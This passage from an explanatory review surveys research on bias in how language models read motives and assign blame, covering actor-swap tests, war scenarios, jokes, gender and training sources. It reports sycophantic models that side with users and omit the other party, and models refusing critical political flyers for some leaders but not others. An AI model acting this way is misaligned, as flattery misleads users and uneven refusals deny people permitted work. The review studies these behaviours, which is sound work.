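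The two results don't necessarily conflict. A third-person account of a post still contains the facts the user chose to include, whereas the rewritten posts in ELEPHANT gave the other person's side. A model's judgement could be unaffected by who is speaking but still be skewed by a one-sided selection of facts, which is the more likely problem when it summarises a document. Newer models may also be better. Llama 4 Scout, the only one of the four models that clearly favoured the user, was also the only one Cheng and colleagues had tested. Running the ELEPHANT pairs on the other three would help separate these explanations.

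Isley and colleagues also criticise ELEPHANT's broader measures of sycophancy, which count things like emotional validation and indirect language. On these measures, models protected users' self-image about 45 percentage points more often than people did. When Isley and colleagues rewrote human comments to sound more receptive, the verdict stayed the same in 97.9 percent of cases but the sycophancy scores rose sharply. Politeness therefore probably explains some of the 45-point gap. This criticism doesn't apply to the 48 percent figure, which counts only verdicts.

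Tone can still affect a verdict. Telling Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive raised its score from 0.47 to 0.56, in the user's favour. When the model wrote its response first and then softened the wording, the score was 0.48. A company that tells its assistant to sound warm might therefore unintentionally make it judge users more charitably.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a cleaner test, which uses 60 disputes with both sides' accounts and changes only which person is labelled "me" and whose account comes first. This separates a preference for the user from a preference for one side's argument. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) compares responses to ambiguous social situations, though with less tight controls. Responses followed the narrator's interpretation in 13 of 36 first-person prompts and 7 of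 36 third-person ones, but with so few prompts, that difference could be chance. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) reports that, for posts from the same Reddit forum, the genders of the people involved can also matter.

When a model summarises events in a way that is charitable to the user, it may do so mainly by leaving things out. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared conversations with a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic model. The sycophantic model mentioned the other person in the conflict less often and was much less likely to prompt the user to consider that person's perspective. If the official herself asked such a model to summarise the email affair, it might well leave out her colleague.

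### Blame and punishment

A test can find that models are much more lenient than people, or no more lenient, depending on a single word in the question. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) describes a study of patients with habits such as smoking and heavy drinking. Models and people almost completely agreed about how *responsible* the patients were for their behaviour. When the question used the word *fault* instead, people's answers changed little, but models assigned much less fault than people did.

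Models can also be harsher than people. In *Outraged AI* (2025), four models could pay to punish someone for dividing money unfairly, and all four did so more often than human participants. The models' punishments jumped as soon as the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14, whereas people punished more as the split became more unequal. This is evidence about punishment rather than how models read motives, since a model could accept that someone meant well and still punish an unequal split.

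The Knobe effect, named after the philosopher Joshua Knobe, is more closely related to motives. It is people's tendency to call a harmful side effect intentional more readily than a helpful one. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports a stronger effect in fine-tuned models than in their pretrained versions. This doesn't mean the models are less charitable than people, who show the effect too. But the pattern resembles some models' ratings of Dr Bauer, which attributed reporting the fraud to good motives and keeping quiet to selfish ones.

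## Does the reading change when the actor changes?

Language models often treat the same act differently depending on which person or country performs it. Studies published in 2026 found this in legal analyses of invented wars, in guesses about why someone told a joke and in verdicts on personal quarrels, but none of them tested summaries. Most of the differences are small, and some may be justified because a name can carry relevant information about the actor.

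### When a name is evidence

An actor swap changes only the name, so if a model's summaries are consistently kinder to party A's officials than to party B's, the names must be the cause. The chief objection is that this difference may be reasonable. Suppose past inquiries found that 10 percent of deletions like this one were cover-ups in one department, and 40 percent in another. Suppose also that a remark like the colleague's is three times as likely to surface when a deletion is a cover-up as when it is routine. By Bayes' rule, the remark multiplies the odds of a cover-up by three. The odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9 in the first department, a probability of 25 percent, and from 4:6 to 12:6 in the second, or 67 percent. A careful reader would therefore suspect the second official much more than the first after reading stories that differ only in the name, and this would be scored as bias in an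 actor swap.

The objection works only if the record bears on the person. A department's history of cover-ups might, but party membership is usually weak evidence of why somebody deleted a folder. The objection also concerns what to believe, whereas a summary is supposed to report what the source contains. A writer who thinks the department's record matters can mention it so that readers can check it. A writer who instead uses "wiped" for one department and "deleted" for the other conveys the suspicion without giving the reason for it.

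Testers can also leave less room for the objection by inventing the event and stating all the relevant facts in the text. Swapping the names in a real event doesn't work, because it makes the text false. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) gave four models neutral descriptions of historical events, each with two opposing national viewpoints. For events involving the United States and China, the models called both viewpoints wrong in 0 to 26 percent of responses when each viewpoint carried the right country's name, and in 14 to 76 percent when the names were swapped. The researchers suggest that the swap confused the models, but a model that knew the history would also have been right to call both viewpoints wrong.

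As another precaution, a tester can run the same swap on control pairs with no relevant record. If names from a live conflict produce a larger difference than fictional or uncontested names do, the cause is something the model has learned about those names. The controls can't show whether it learned prejudice, relevant history or a safety rule about sensitive subjects. To help distinguish these, the tester could add evidence that makes the record irrelevant, such as the monthly deletion log. If the model still treated the two officials differently, the difference would be much harder to justify.

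### Invented wars with the roles reversed

Poli-Bias, the August 2026 test by Abboud and colleagues, uses both precautions. Its 61 scenarios, written with help from international law researchers, cover war crimes, crimes against humanity, genocide, aggression and violations at sea. In one, Russian forces bomb an apartment building in "Eastville" in 2028 to kill a single suspected militant, and 106 Ukrainian civilians die. In the swapped version, Ukrainian forces drop the bomb and 106 Russian civilians die. These scenarios are less ambiguous than the deleted emails, since most leave little doubt about what happened or whether it was wrong.

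The test uses 32 pairs of countries. Sixteen are contested, meaning that the two countries are in a serious dispute or their forces have clashed since 2020. The controls are eight peaceful pairs, such as France and Germany, and eight fictional ones. For each scenario a model did one of four tasks: classify the act under international law, rate its severity, defend the aggressor or argue the target's case. Seven open-weight models received 800 pairs of prompts each, 5,600 in total.

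Claude Opus 4.5 then compared the two responses in each pair on five dimensions:

- framing: loaded or neutral language
- severity: how serious the harm appears
- argument: how fully the response argues for each side
- legal standards: which rules it applies, and how strictly
- attribution: how clearly it says who is responsible

Each dimension gets a score from 0 to 3, so the total runs from 0 to 15. A 1 is a small difference that leaves the conclusions unchanged, and a 3 could be two different legal conclusions from the same facts. The last column of the table excludes pairs in which the model rejected the scenario's premise, for example by objecting that the events never happened.

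| Model | Contested pairs | Control pairs | Gap | Contested pairs, no rejected premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.87 | 2.23 | 0.64 | 2.83 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.95 | 2.45 | 0.50 | 2.95 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 3.78 | 2.90 | 0.88 | 3.75 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.16 | 2.43 | 1.73 | 3.11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.53 | 3.75 | 0.78 | 4.52 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4.95 | 3.63 | 1.32 | 4.87 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 4.96 | 2.85 | 2.11 | 3.27 |

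Every model was less even-handed with contested pairs. The gaps are modest, but chance is unlikely to explain any of them. Gemma's gap is equivalent to one extra minor inconsistency in every two pairs of responses, and the largest gap is equivalent to about two in every pair.

Most of each total is ordinary variation. When Abboud and colleagues reworded only the prompt's opening, responses to contested scenarios still differed by 2.54 points, about two thirds of the 3.78-point difference after a swap. Differences in argument were nearly as large after rewording (0.94) as after a swap (1.10). The swap had a clearer effect on framing, where the score doubled from 0.30 to 0.62. Framing also rose the most from control pairs to contested ones, by 0.31 on average, followed by attribution (0.25) and severity (0.24). Those three dimensions are the closest to charity, since they cover how a response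 words an act, whom it holds responsible and how bad it makes the act sound.

The rejected premises show how the objection about records works in practice. In one pair, Qwen3.5-397B accepted that Saudi Arabia had bombed an apartment building in Yemen. When Yemen was the attacker, the model added that Yemen's forces have no capacity to drop 2,000-pound bombs, and called its analysis hypothetical. The correction may well be accurate, but the model cast doubt on the same accusation only when it was made against Yemen.

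This happened in 14.2 percent of that model's contested pairs and even more often with Qwen3.5-122B, but in at most 2.8 percent of pairs for the other five. Excluding pairs with a rejected premise lowers Qwen3.5-122B's contested score from 4.96 to 3.27, not far above its control score of 2.85. Telling it to assume that the stated facts were accurate also lowered its score, by 1.08 points. Much of the largest gap in the study therefore comes from how plausible the model found each version. Using an act that any actor could plausibly have performed, such as deleting a folder, would largely avoid this problem.

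Refusals can also make a model look fairer than it is. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest contested score, but it refused 21.1 percent of the prompts. It usually refused both versions of a scenario, which counts as equal treatment.

### Which country got the milder treatment?

The 15-point score measures how much two responses differ, but not the direction of the difference. A model that always favoured China over Taiwan could therefore get the same score as an erratic model that favoured each of them half the time.

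Abboud and colleagues therefore also had the grader name the country that came out better on each dimension. They combined those judgements into one verdict per pair of responses, which was "neither" when the balance was close. The table shows the results for the four country pairs with the highest disparity scores, pooled across the seven models.

| Countries | Disparity score | First favoured | Second favoured | Neither |
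|---|---|---|---|---|
| China–Taiwan | 5.33 | 106 | 96 | 57 |
| Russia–Ukraine | 5.24 | 28 | 176 | 48 |
| Israel–Palestine | 4.85 | 102 | 75 | 82 |
| Iran–Israel | 4.56 | 22 | 171 | 66 |

China and Taiwan had the highest disparity and almost no overall lean. Iran and Israel had a lower disparity, but Israel came out better nearly eight times as often as Iran. The models also favoured South Korea over North Korea by 192 to 23 and the United States over China by 154 to 48. (Whether such preferences already exist in base models or arise in post-training is a separate question.)

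The missing sign matters most for the two Qwen models, which a Chinese company developed. Their disparity scores were 1.63 and 2.43 points higher on pairs involving China than on other contested pairs, while no other model's rose by more than 0.55. The scores alone can't show whether the Qwen models favoured China or treated it more harshly, because either would raise them just as much.

Even the signed results measure more than charity. A country counts as favoured if the model describes its attacks more gently, but also if the model shows it more sympathy as a victim. Only the first is a charitable reading of what the country did.

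The direction of the disparity also depends partly on the grader. Hiding the countries' names from the grader barely changed the disparity scores, but it shifted the verdicts on who benefited. In the subset graded both ways, the share of verdicts favouring the United States over China fell from 79 to 54 percent, and the share favouring Israel over Iran fell from 87 to 64 percent. Ukraine's share against Russia fell less, from 82 to 72 percent. Each figure rests on only a few dozen verdicts. The grader may have been biased or may have needed the names to understand the responses, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations. A second prompt that asked only which country came out better also reversed the result for three contested pairs, including China–Taiwan and Israel–Palestine.

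Human checks of the grader's scores were fairly reassuring. Two annotators scored 50 pairs of responses without seeing those scores. On the half drawn at random, they agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.81, using a version that gives partial credit for near misses, and the grader's agreement with them was 0.69. On the other half, chosen because two model graders had disagreed most about those pairs, the grader's agreement with the annotators fell to 0.24. When the grader and the annotators both named a favoured country, they named the same one 96 percent of the time.

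### The same joke from a different speaker

Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, used a measure that keeps the direction of the difference. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a joke and the identities of its speaker and listener, and asked whether the speaker's intent was malicious, benign or uncertain. They then swapped the two identities and kept the joke the same. This task tests motive attribution, and it is closer to the email case than the war scenarios are because a joke's wording rarely settles what the speaker meant.

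The measure gives each answer a value V: +1 for malicious, 0 for uncertain and −1 for benign. For two groups A and B,

bias(A, B) = mean over all jokes of [V(A to B) − V(B to A)]

Here "A to B" means that someone from group A tells the joke to someone from group B. The result runs from −2 to +2, and a positive result means that the model finds A's jokes to B more malicious than B's jokes to A. This invented case uses four jokes:

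| Joke | Wealthy speaker, poor listener | Poor speaker, wealthy listener | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | malicious (+1) | benign (−1) | +2 |
| 2 | malicious (+1) | malicious (+1) | 0 |
| 3 | uncertain (0) | benign (−1) | +1 |
| 4 | benign (−1) | uncertain (0) | −1 |

The differences add up to +2, so the bias is 2 / 4 = +0.50, and the poor speaker gets the more charitable reading on average. Without the signs, the average difference would be (2 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1.00, which shows more disagreement between the two versions but doesn't show which speaker benefited.

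The test included 400 jokes that don't mention any group. The largest bias was between able-bodied and physically disabled people, at 0.501. Models called a joke malicious 46.2 percent of the time when an able-bodied speaker told it to a disabled listener, and 21.4 percent of the time when the roles were reversed. Between wealthy and poor people the bias was 0.397, and the corresponding rates were 51.5 and 31.2 percent. The models rarely answered "uncertain", so the bias is roughly twice the difference between the two rates.

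The bias was usually larger for jokes that insulted a third group. Models called a joke about Chinese people malicious 73.1 percent of the time when a White speaker told it to a Black listener, but 44.3 percent of the time when a Black speaker told it to a White listener. The listener's race does not seem like a good reason to judge an insult to Chinese people so much more harshly.

For other jokes, the objection about relevant differences is partly right, because the same line can be friendly between equals and cruel from someone with more power. Kim and colleagues accept this and don't aim for identical treatment. They want models to answer "uncertain" when they know too little to judge, much as an open summary would leave the official's motive unsettled. We also can't tell from their scores whether the models are more suspicious than people, who may judge the same jokes just as unequally.

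As in the war scenarios, swapping roles limits what the measure can show because it changes both the actor and the target. If a model interprets a wealthy person's joke to a poor person as more malicious than the reverse, it may be judging wealthy speakers more harshly, judging poor speakers more leniently, or judging jokes more harshly when the listener is poor. The measure would give the same positive number in all three cases.

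### Changing one person at a time

*Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (October 2026) avoids this problem by varying each person's gender separately. The study used 11,270 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, each about a conflict with one other person. GPT-4o rewrote each post in four versions, covering every combination of male and female for the poster and the other person. Four models then decided whether the poster was to blame.

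| Model | Verdicts that changed | Changes that favoured women | Odds of blame if the poster is a woman | Odds of blame if the other party is a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 6.3% | 64% | 26% lower | 3.5 times as high |
| GPT-5 mini | 10.7% | 73% | 35% lower | 9.2 times as high |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.2% | 73% | 52% lower | 8.1 times as high |
| Qwen-32B | 19.1% | 64% | 9% lower | 2.7 times as high |

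The models judged posters somewhat more leniently when the poster was a woman, and much more harshly when the other party in the conflict was a woman. They also rated the other party on scales from 1 to 10. When that person was a woman, the models found her more sympathetic (by 0.42 to 0.50 points) and less responsible for the conflict (by 0.34 to 0.55 points), although she had done the same things.

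The odds make the effect look bigger than it usually is. If a post has a 1 percent chance of a guilty verdict, multiplying the odds by 9.2 raises the chance to about 8.5 percent, and the verdict will normally stay the same. Changes that favoured women outnumbered changes that favoured men by only 1.7 to 5.2 percent of all comparisons. The models sometimes gave a different verdict when they judged the same version again, so many individual changes are probably noise, but noise should favour men and women equally.

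In a check of 50 rewrites, the intended gender was clear for the other party every time and for the poster 92 percent of the time. A more serious problem is that changing one person's gender in a romantic conflict also changes whether the couple is same-sex. In the paper's main example, a man refuses to move near his partner's university. Three of the four models cleared him when the partner was his boyfriend and blamed him when she was his girlfriend. Either the partner's gender or the type of couple could explain the difference.

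The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on 6,855 conflicts that weren't romantic. The odds of blame still rose for every model when the other party was a woman, but only by a factor of about 2 to 4. The leniency toward women who posted remained clear in three of the four models.

In the email case, a tester who swapped only the official's party might miss an effect of the colleague's party. A model might give more weight to an accusation from a colleague in one party than from a colleague in another, and so write a harsher summary of the accused official. The tester can avoid this by using the same four-version design and varying each person's party separately.

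### Swapping a name or adding an accusation

A change of wording can matter more than a change of actor. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) compared the two using reports of violence in Nigeria and Cameroon from ACLED, an organisation that records conflict events. Models sorted each report into one of six categories. Choosing between "battle" and "violence against civilians" is a kind of reading, because the second label accuses the attacker of targeting people who weren't fighting.

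Substituting actors, such as replacing "police" with "unidentified armed group", changed the labels about as often as harmless edits did. In Cameroon, Mistral 7B's label changed in 13.3 percent of cases after either kind of edit. Gemma 3 4B's changed in 11.1 percent of cases after a substitution and 6.7 percent after a harmless edit, while Llama 3.2 3B's changed in 11.1 percent after a substitution and 26.7 percent after a harmless edit. The samples were too small to detect anything but a large effect. Muki and Owolabi also deliberately chose events with little ambiguity for this part of the study. That is sensible for finding errors, but a model has the most room to favour one actor when the facts are unclear. The rates also do not show whether the changed labels were more or less favourable to the actor.

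Words of condemnation had a clearer effect, at least in Nigeria. Adding "unprovoked" changed 21.1 percent of labels there and "using excessive force" changed 19.3 percent, compared with 4.4 percent for harmless edits. In Cameroon, neither phrase made a reliable difference. Adding "violating human rights" changed 66.7 percent of labels in Cameroon, but that was four of only six cases.

Muki and Owolabi treat these changes as signs that models respond to rhetoric instead of facts. That is fair for an adverb like "brutally", but "unprovoked" is a claim about what happened, and it gives some reason to doubt that an attack was a battle. Swapping the actor keeps such claims fixed, so the results are easier to interpret.

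The paper also reports large gaps between state forces and other armed groups that were measured without swapping the actors. In Nigeria, Llama was 36 percentage points less likely to label an event as violence against civilians when the actor was a state force. But these were different events, and soldiers and militias may have done different things. One of the two models that the researchers had trained on ACLED data had a gap of 31 points while labelling 97 percent of the events correctly. With so few errors, at least 25 points of that gap must already exist in ACLED's labels. The objection about differing records therefore applies here too, and it can't be ruled out without a swap.

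Error rates are a little more informative. Among Nigerian events that ACLED labels as violence against civilians, Mistral's recognition rate was 22.5 percentage points lower when a state force was responsible. But the reports of state violence may have been vaguer or harder to classify.

### Do chatbots criticise Western leaders more?

Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (July 2026) drew attention to what looks like an actor gap between national leaders. It reported on a study by the Oversight Board, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies in March 2026, using developer APIs rather than chatbots.

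The researchers chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). They asked the models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about each place's leaders and institutions. On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests about the restrictive places and 14 percent of requests about the permissive ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping. The permissive group is only loosely "Western", since it includes Japan, Taiwan and Chile.

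This resembles a swap because the prompts are templates with a blank for the name, but more than the name changes. The flyer template says only that there is a protest and asks for a critique, so the model has to supply the facts, which are different for every leader. The likely consequences also differ. A flyer against the king of Thailand could put someone in prison, while one against King Charles almost certainly wouldn't. A model that refused the first out of concern for the protester would be applying the same rule to both requests, and needn't have a kinder view of the Thai king. The rule might still be a bad one, and the Oversight Board argues that following it spreads censorship to countries where the speech is legal.

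The other results support this distinction. When the researchers asked whether the user should support each government, the models that answered were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive ones. Llama 4 Maverick refused 30 percent of the requests for critical material about restrictive places and none about permissive places. Yet whenever it gave an opinion on supporting a leader or institution from a restrictive place, it advised against doing so, usually citing human rights. Models were less likely to say there were good reasons to protest against restrictive governments than against permissive ones, but they often cited the danger to protesters.

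A refusal to write a flyer is therefore weak evidence of how charitably a model would describe a leader's conduct. To test that, the researchers would need a single invented event, such as a leader's office deleting a folder of emails two days before an inquiry. They could then change only the leader's name and ask for a summary each time.

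## Where does a model's default reading come from?

A model's default reading could come from its pretraining text, its post-training, the language of the prompt or the documents it is given. Researchers have found evidence for all four, mostly by asking models about politics and international disputes. None of these studies traced a charitable or uncharitable lean in summaries to its source. The source matters to a developer who wants to remove a lean, because changing an instruction or a search tool is much cheaper than training a new base model.

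### Training text

If most news reports in a base model's training text hint at a cover-up when an official deletes files, the model becomes more likely to write that the next such official "wiped" them. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, looked for this kind of influence in politics. They sampled documents from six datasets used to train three families of open models, and had other language models label each document's leaning. The pre-training datasets had 1.7 to 2.6 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. The ratios were 4.5 and 6.3 in the two post-training datasets, although political documents were rarer there.

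They then compared the documents' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, with the models' responses to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. The average correlation was 0.88. The correlation was already above 0.9 for the base version of OLMo 3, the only family with public data for both training stages.

This evidence is weaker than it appears because each correlation rests on eight points. The pre-training datasets also correlated with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model would probably match another model's training data about as well as its own.

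Training text can change how a model describes people in power. In an experiment reported in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) continued the pre-training of Llama-2-13b on news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. When prompted in Chinese, after as few as 6,400 documents, the retrained model gave a more pro-government response than the original nearly 80 percent of the time.

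The retrained model's training ended with a high concentration of this material, which probably exaggerates the effect. State-coordinated news made up only 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a large public training dataset. But the share reached 24 percent among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, which are likely to matter most when a model writes about an official.

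*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) also points to pre-training. The paper tracks social biases across more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at points during training. The biases appeared very early in pre-training, and their overall level then stayed stable through post-training.

### Post-training

Bladon and Bent (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion about countries in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*. They compared the base and chat versions of seven open models, three from Western developers and four from Chinese ones. Their 79 scenarios have blanks for two countries, and some are as ambiguous as the deleted emails. In one, a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft that has entered its airspace. One government says the crew made a navigation error, and the other says the incursion was deliberate.

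Bladon and Bent filled the blanks with 28 pairs of countries and asked each model which country had acted more justifiably, and also which had acted *less* justifiably. A model that favours China should name China in answer to the first question and the other country in answer to the second. If it names China both times, it is probably reacting to the wording or the order of the names. Only 31 scenarios passed this check often enough to stay in the main analysis, though a looser rule that kept 75 gave results in the same direction.

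The models had to answer A or B, and the researchers recorded the probability of each letter. They report the result as log-odds:

log-odds = ln(probability of choosing China / probability of choosing the other country)

If a model gives China a probability of 0.75 and the other country 0.25, the odds are 3 to 1 and the log-odds are ln 3, or about 1.10. Log-odds of zero mean no preference, and a negative value means the model favours the other country.

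These are the results for the Chinese models, with prompts in English:

| Model | Base version | Chat version | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 9B | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

Qwen's base version was close to neutral, with a probability of about 46 percent for China. The chat version's log-odds of +2.91 correspond to about 95 percent. Bladon and Bent call this an 18-fold change in the odds, but 18-fold is the change from even odds. The full shift from the base version is 3.06 in log-odds, which is about a 21-fold change in the odds.

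The three Western models shifted away from China by 0.72 to 2.04. Bladon and Bent therefore say that six of the seven families moved towards their developer's country or region, but for the Western models this only means that they became less favourable to China. The chat version of Mistral, developed by a French company, was unfavourable to France in English (−1.46). Among the Chinese models, only Qwen ended up clearly favourable to China.

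Seven families are too few to settle whether the pattern is general. If each family were equally likely to move either way, at least six would move in the same direction in 12.5 percent of such studies (the paper's binomial p-value). A t-test, which also accounts for the size of each shift, gives p = 0.032. Two of the families also have measurement problems. The base version of Mistral put only 0.04 percent of its probability on A or B, so its preference between them is hard to interpret, and GLM's base version may already have had some post-training. Without those two, four of five families moved toward their developer's side, which would happen by chance about 19 percent of the time.

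The result for Qwen alone is harder to dismiss. It held up when the researchers reworded the question. Among invented countries, Qwen rated the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong highest and the English-sounding Bretherland lowest, so knowledge of what real countries have done can't be the whole explanation. An instruction to answer as neutrally as possible reduced the lean by a little under half. The newer Qwen models in Poli-Bias also handled pairs involving China less evenly than other contested pairs, although those scores don't show which side the models favoured.

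Qwen's lean was much weaker, however, when Bladon and Bent asked each chat model to explain its reasoning in a sentence or two before answering. Qwen sided with China in only about half of its 60 responses, and tended to pick whichever country was option B and write a justification to match. The underlying probabilities still favoured China slightly, at +0.84, but a reader would have seen almost no overall lean. Mistral and Gemma still sided against China in roughly 70 to 75 percent of their written responses. A lean in letter probabilities may therefore be a poor guide to the lean of a summary.

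The study also can't rule out that the base models had preferences the test missed. *The Neutral Mask* shows how this could happen. Its author, Wendy Tam, gave the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B the same 84 sentence beginnings. The base version continued "The Heritage Foundation promotes..." in the conservative think tank's own voice, and used "we" when completing a sentence about the American Civil Liberties Union. It called Medicare for All "a disaster for the American people" but described abortion access as a right. The post-trained version described the organisations from the outside and listed arguments on both sides.

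A base model like this may have an average lean near zero because it writes in a different voice for each prompt. On the email story, it might write one summary like a government press release and the next like an opposition blog. Post-training would then turn this mixture into one habitual reading, which could leave the question open, as in Tam's examples, or favour one side, as with Qwen.

These studies needn't contradict one another, because different leans may form at different stages. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) distinguishes "deep" biases, which are largely set in pre-training and stay near that level afterwards, from "shallow" ones, which grow with each stage of post-training. This growth raises the total share of biased results from 35.8 percent after the first stage to 51.5 percent after the last. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* surveys earlier work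 and reports that post-training often reduces bias when a prompt states a person's race, but can leave it in place when the prompt only hints at race, for instance through dialect. A tester who names the official's party might therefore find less bias than one who lets the model infer it.

Bladon and Bent can't tell which part of post-training caused the shifts, or whether any developer intended them. A preference for one country could be a side effect of training a model to be helpful or to avoid certain subjects. Testing this would require models with public checkpoints from each stage, such as OLMo.

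### Does the model hide its suspicions?

Post-training could also teach a model not to report an uncharitable reading. In the whistleblower studies, models rated hostile motives lower than people did, which may mean that they detected little hostility or that they had learned not to report it. Wu and Shi tried to distinguish these explanations by comparing the post-trained Gemma 4 12B's ratings with its internal state.

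As a model processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights so that the total is high for texts with a certain property and low for texts without it. Wu and Shi trained a probe for each of their four motives on short texts about 70 everyday events, such as telling a coach or a landlord about something. Each event had four versions, which differed only in the sentence that explained why the person acted.

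They then applied the probes at the point where Gemma was about to rate Dr Bauer, the physician who reports a colleague's fraud. To compare the probe's result with the rating, they put both on a scale where 1 is the average for texts that state the motive and 0 is the average for texts that state its opposite. They treated hostility as the opposite of duty, and self-interest as the opposite of helping. The table shows the results for the two versions of the story in their preregistered test.

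| Motive | Told the hospital: probe | Told the hospital: rating | Told the authorities: probe | Told the authorities: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Helping | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Hostility | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

For self-interest and hostility, the differences between the probe's results and Gemma's ratings were within the margin of error, so there was no clear sign of suspicion that the ratings left out. For duty and helping, the ratings were about 0.5 to 0.7 higher than the probe's results. Gemma even rated Dr Bauer higher for duty than it rated people in texts that stated they acted from duty.

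The finding is more convincing for hostility than for self-interest. When Wu and Shi added a sentence that gave Dr Bauer a grudge, the hostility probe rose by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20, so both could detect a motive that the story only implied. A sentence that made the two physicians rivals for a job raised the self-interest rating by 0.50 but the self-interest probe by only 0.03. That probe apparently misses some implied self-interest, so its low results are weaker evidence that Gemma detected no self-interest.

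Wu and Shi also ran the base version of Gemma. Its hostility readings were no higher than those of the post-trained version, which suggests that post-training didn't remove an existing tendency towards hostile readings. This evidence is weak, because few layers of the base version passed the researchers' checks and its ratings varied too little for a proper comparison.

A probe can show that a model contains some information, but the model may not use it. Steering tests this by changing the model's activations and checking whether its output changes. Wu and Shi took the average activations for texts with a hostile motive and subtracted the average for texts with the opposite motive. When they added 0.88 times that difference to Gemma's activations just before it gave a rating, its average hostility rating matched the human average. The same method matched the human averages for self-interest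 at 0.92 and, pushing in the other direction, for helping at 0.27.

The duty rating, by contrast, barely moved until the fraction reached 0.8, and then dropped from 0.26 points above the human average to 0.80 below it. Every push also changed the ratings for other motives. For example, the one that corrected hostility increased Gemma's overestimate of helping from 0.53 to 0.78 points. No single push made Gemma's ratings resemble people's on all four motives.

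Wu and Shi argue that the two biases need different remedies. If a model's ratings show more duty than its internal representations do, a developer could correct the ratings, for example by calibrating them against human answers. This correction wouldn't fix the missing hostility. A model trained to mention bad motives more often, without getting better at detecting them, might hint at a cover-up in the email story whether or not the colleague had said anything.

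These internal results come from a single model with 12 billion parameters. A linear probe finds only information that a weighted sum can pick out, so the model may still represent suspicion when the probe's output is near zero. The results also come from Gemma rating statements in a survey. When it writes a summary, its choice between "deleted" and "wiped" may depend on other parts of its internal state.

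### The language of the prompt

A model can describe the same government differently depending on the language of the prompt. Waight and colleagues showed annotators pairs of responses from commercial models to the same questions about China's leaders and institutions, one prompted in Chinese and one in English. Without knowing which was which, the annotators found the Chinese-prompted response more favourable in 75.3 percent of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models prompted in the local language also tended to describe the government more favourably where the press was less free.

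Training text is a plausible source of a model's default reading. A government that controls the press also controls much of what a model can learn from in that country's language, especially if few others publish in it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media make up as much as 17.8 percent of web data in Uyghur.

The effect of prompt language is hard to separate from the effect of the developer's location. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a developer's region affects its choice of training data, the languages it supports and the rules it applies to responses. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) separates the two effects by testing several model families in Chinese and English. Framing that matched the Chinese state's position appeared in 16 percent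 of responses to Chinese prompts and 6 percent of responses to English ones. The increase from English to Chinese was similar across families, which suggests that prompt language has an effect independent of the developer's location.

Bladon and Bent's results are less clear. Five of their seven chat models became more favourable to China in Chinese, which could easily be chance. But all seven *base* models did too, although most of the shifts were small. This seems to conflict with the title *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, because base models haven't been through post-training. However, a language model translated the scenarios, so differences in the translation could explain the shifts.

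Mistral's chat version changed a great deal with the language. Its log-odds for favouring France went from −1.46 in English to +0.45 in French. The researchers also mixed English and Chinese within a prompt to see which part mattered for Mistral's view of China:

| Scenario | Question | Log-odds for China |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | −3.02 |
| English | Chinese | −1.09 |
| Chinese | English | −0.03 |
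| Chinese | Chinese | −0.07 |

Bladon and Bent conclude that the scenario's language accounts for nearly all of the change. Switching only that language produced the whole change, but switching only the question's language also produced about two thirds of it. The exact sizes are uncertain because Mistral often put little probability on either answer letter in English. If the pattern holds for summaries, someone who asks in English for a summary of a Chinese article could get one that leans differently from a summary of the article's English translation.

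### Pages from the web

When a user supplies the article, the summary's framing could easily come from the article's. A chatbot with web search also has to find its own sources, and it can favour one reading at each step. If someone asks about the deleted emails, a search for "official email cover-up" will return different pages from a search for "government records deletion policy".

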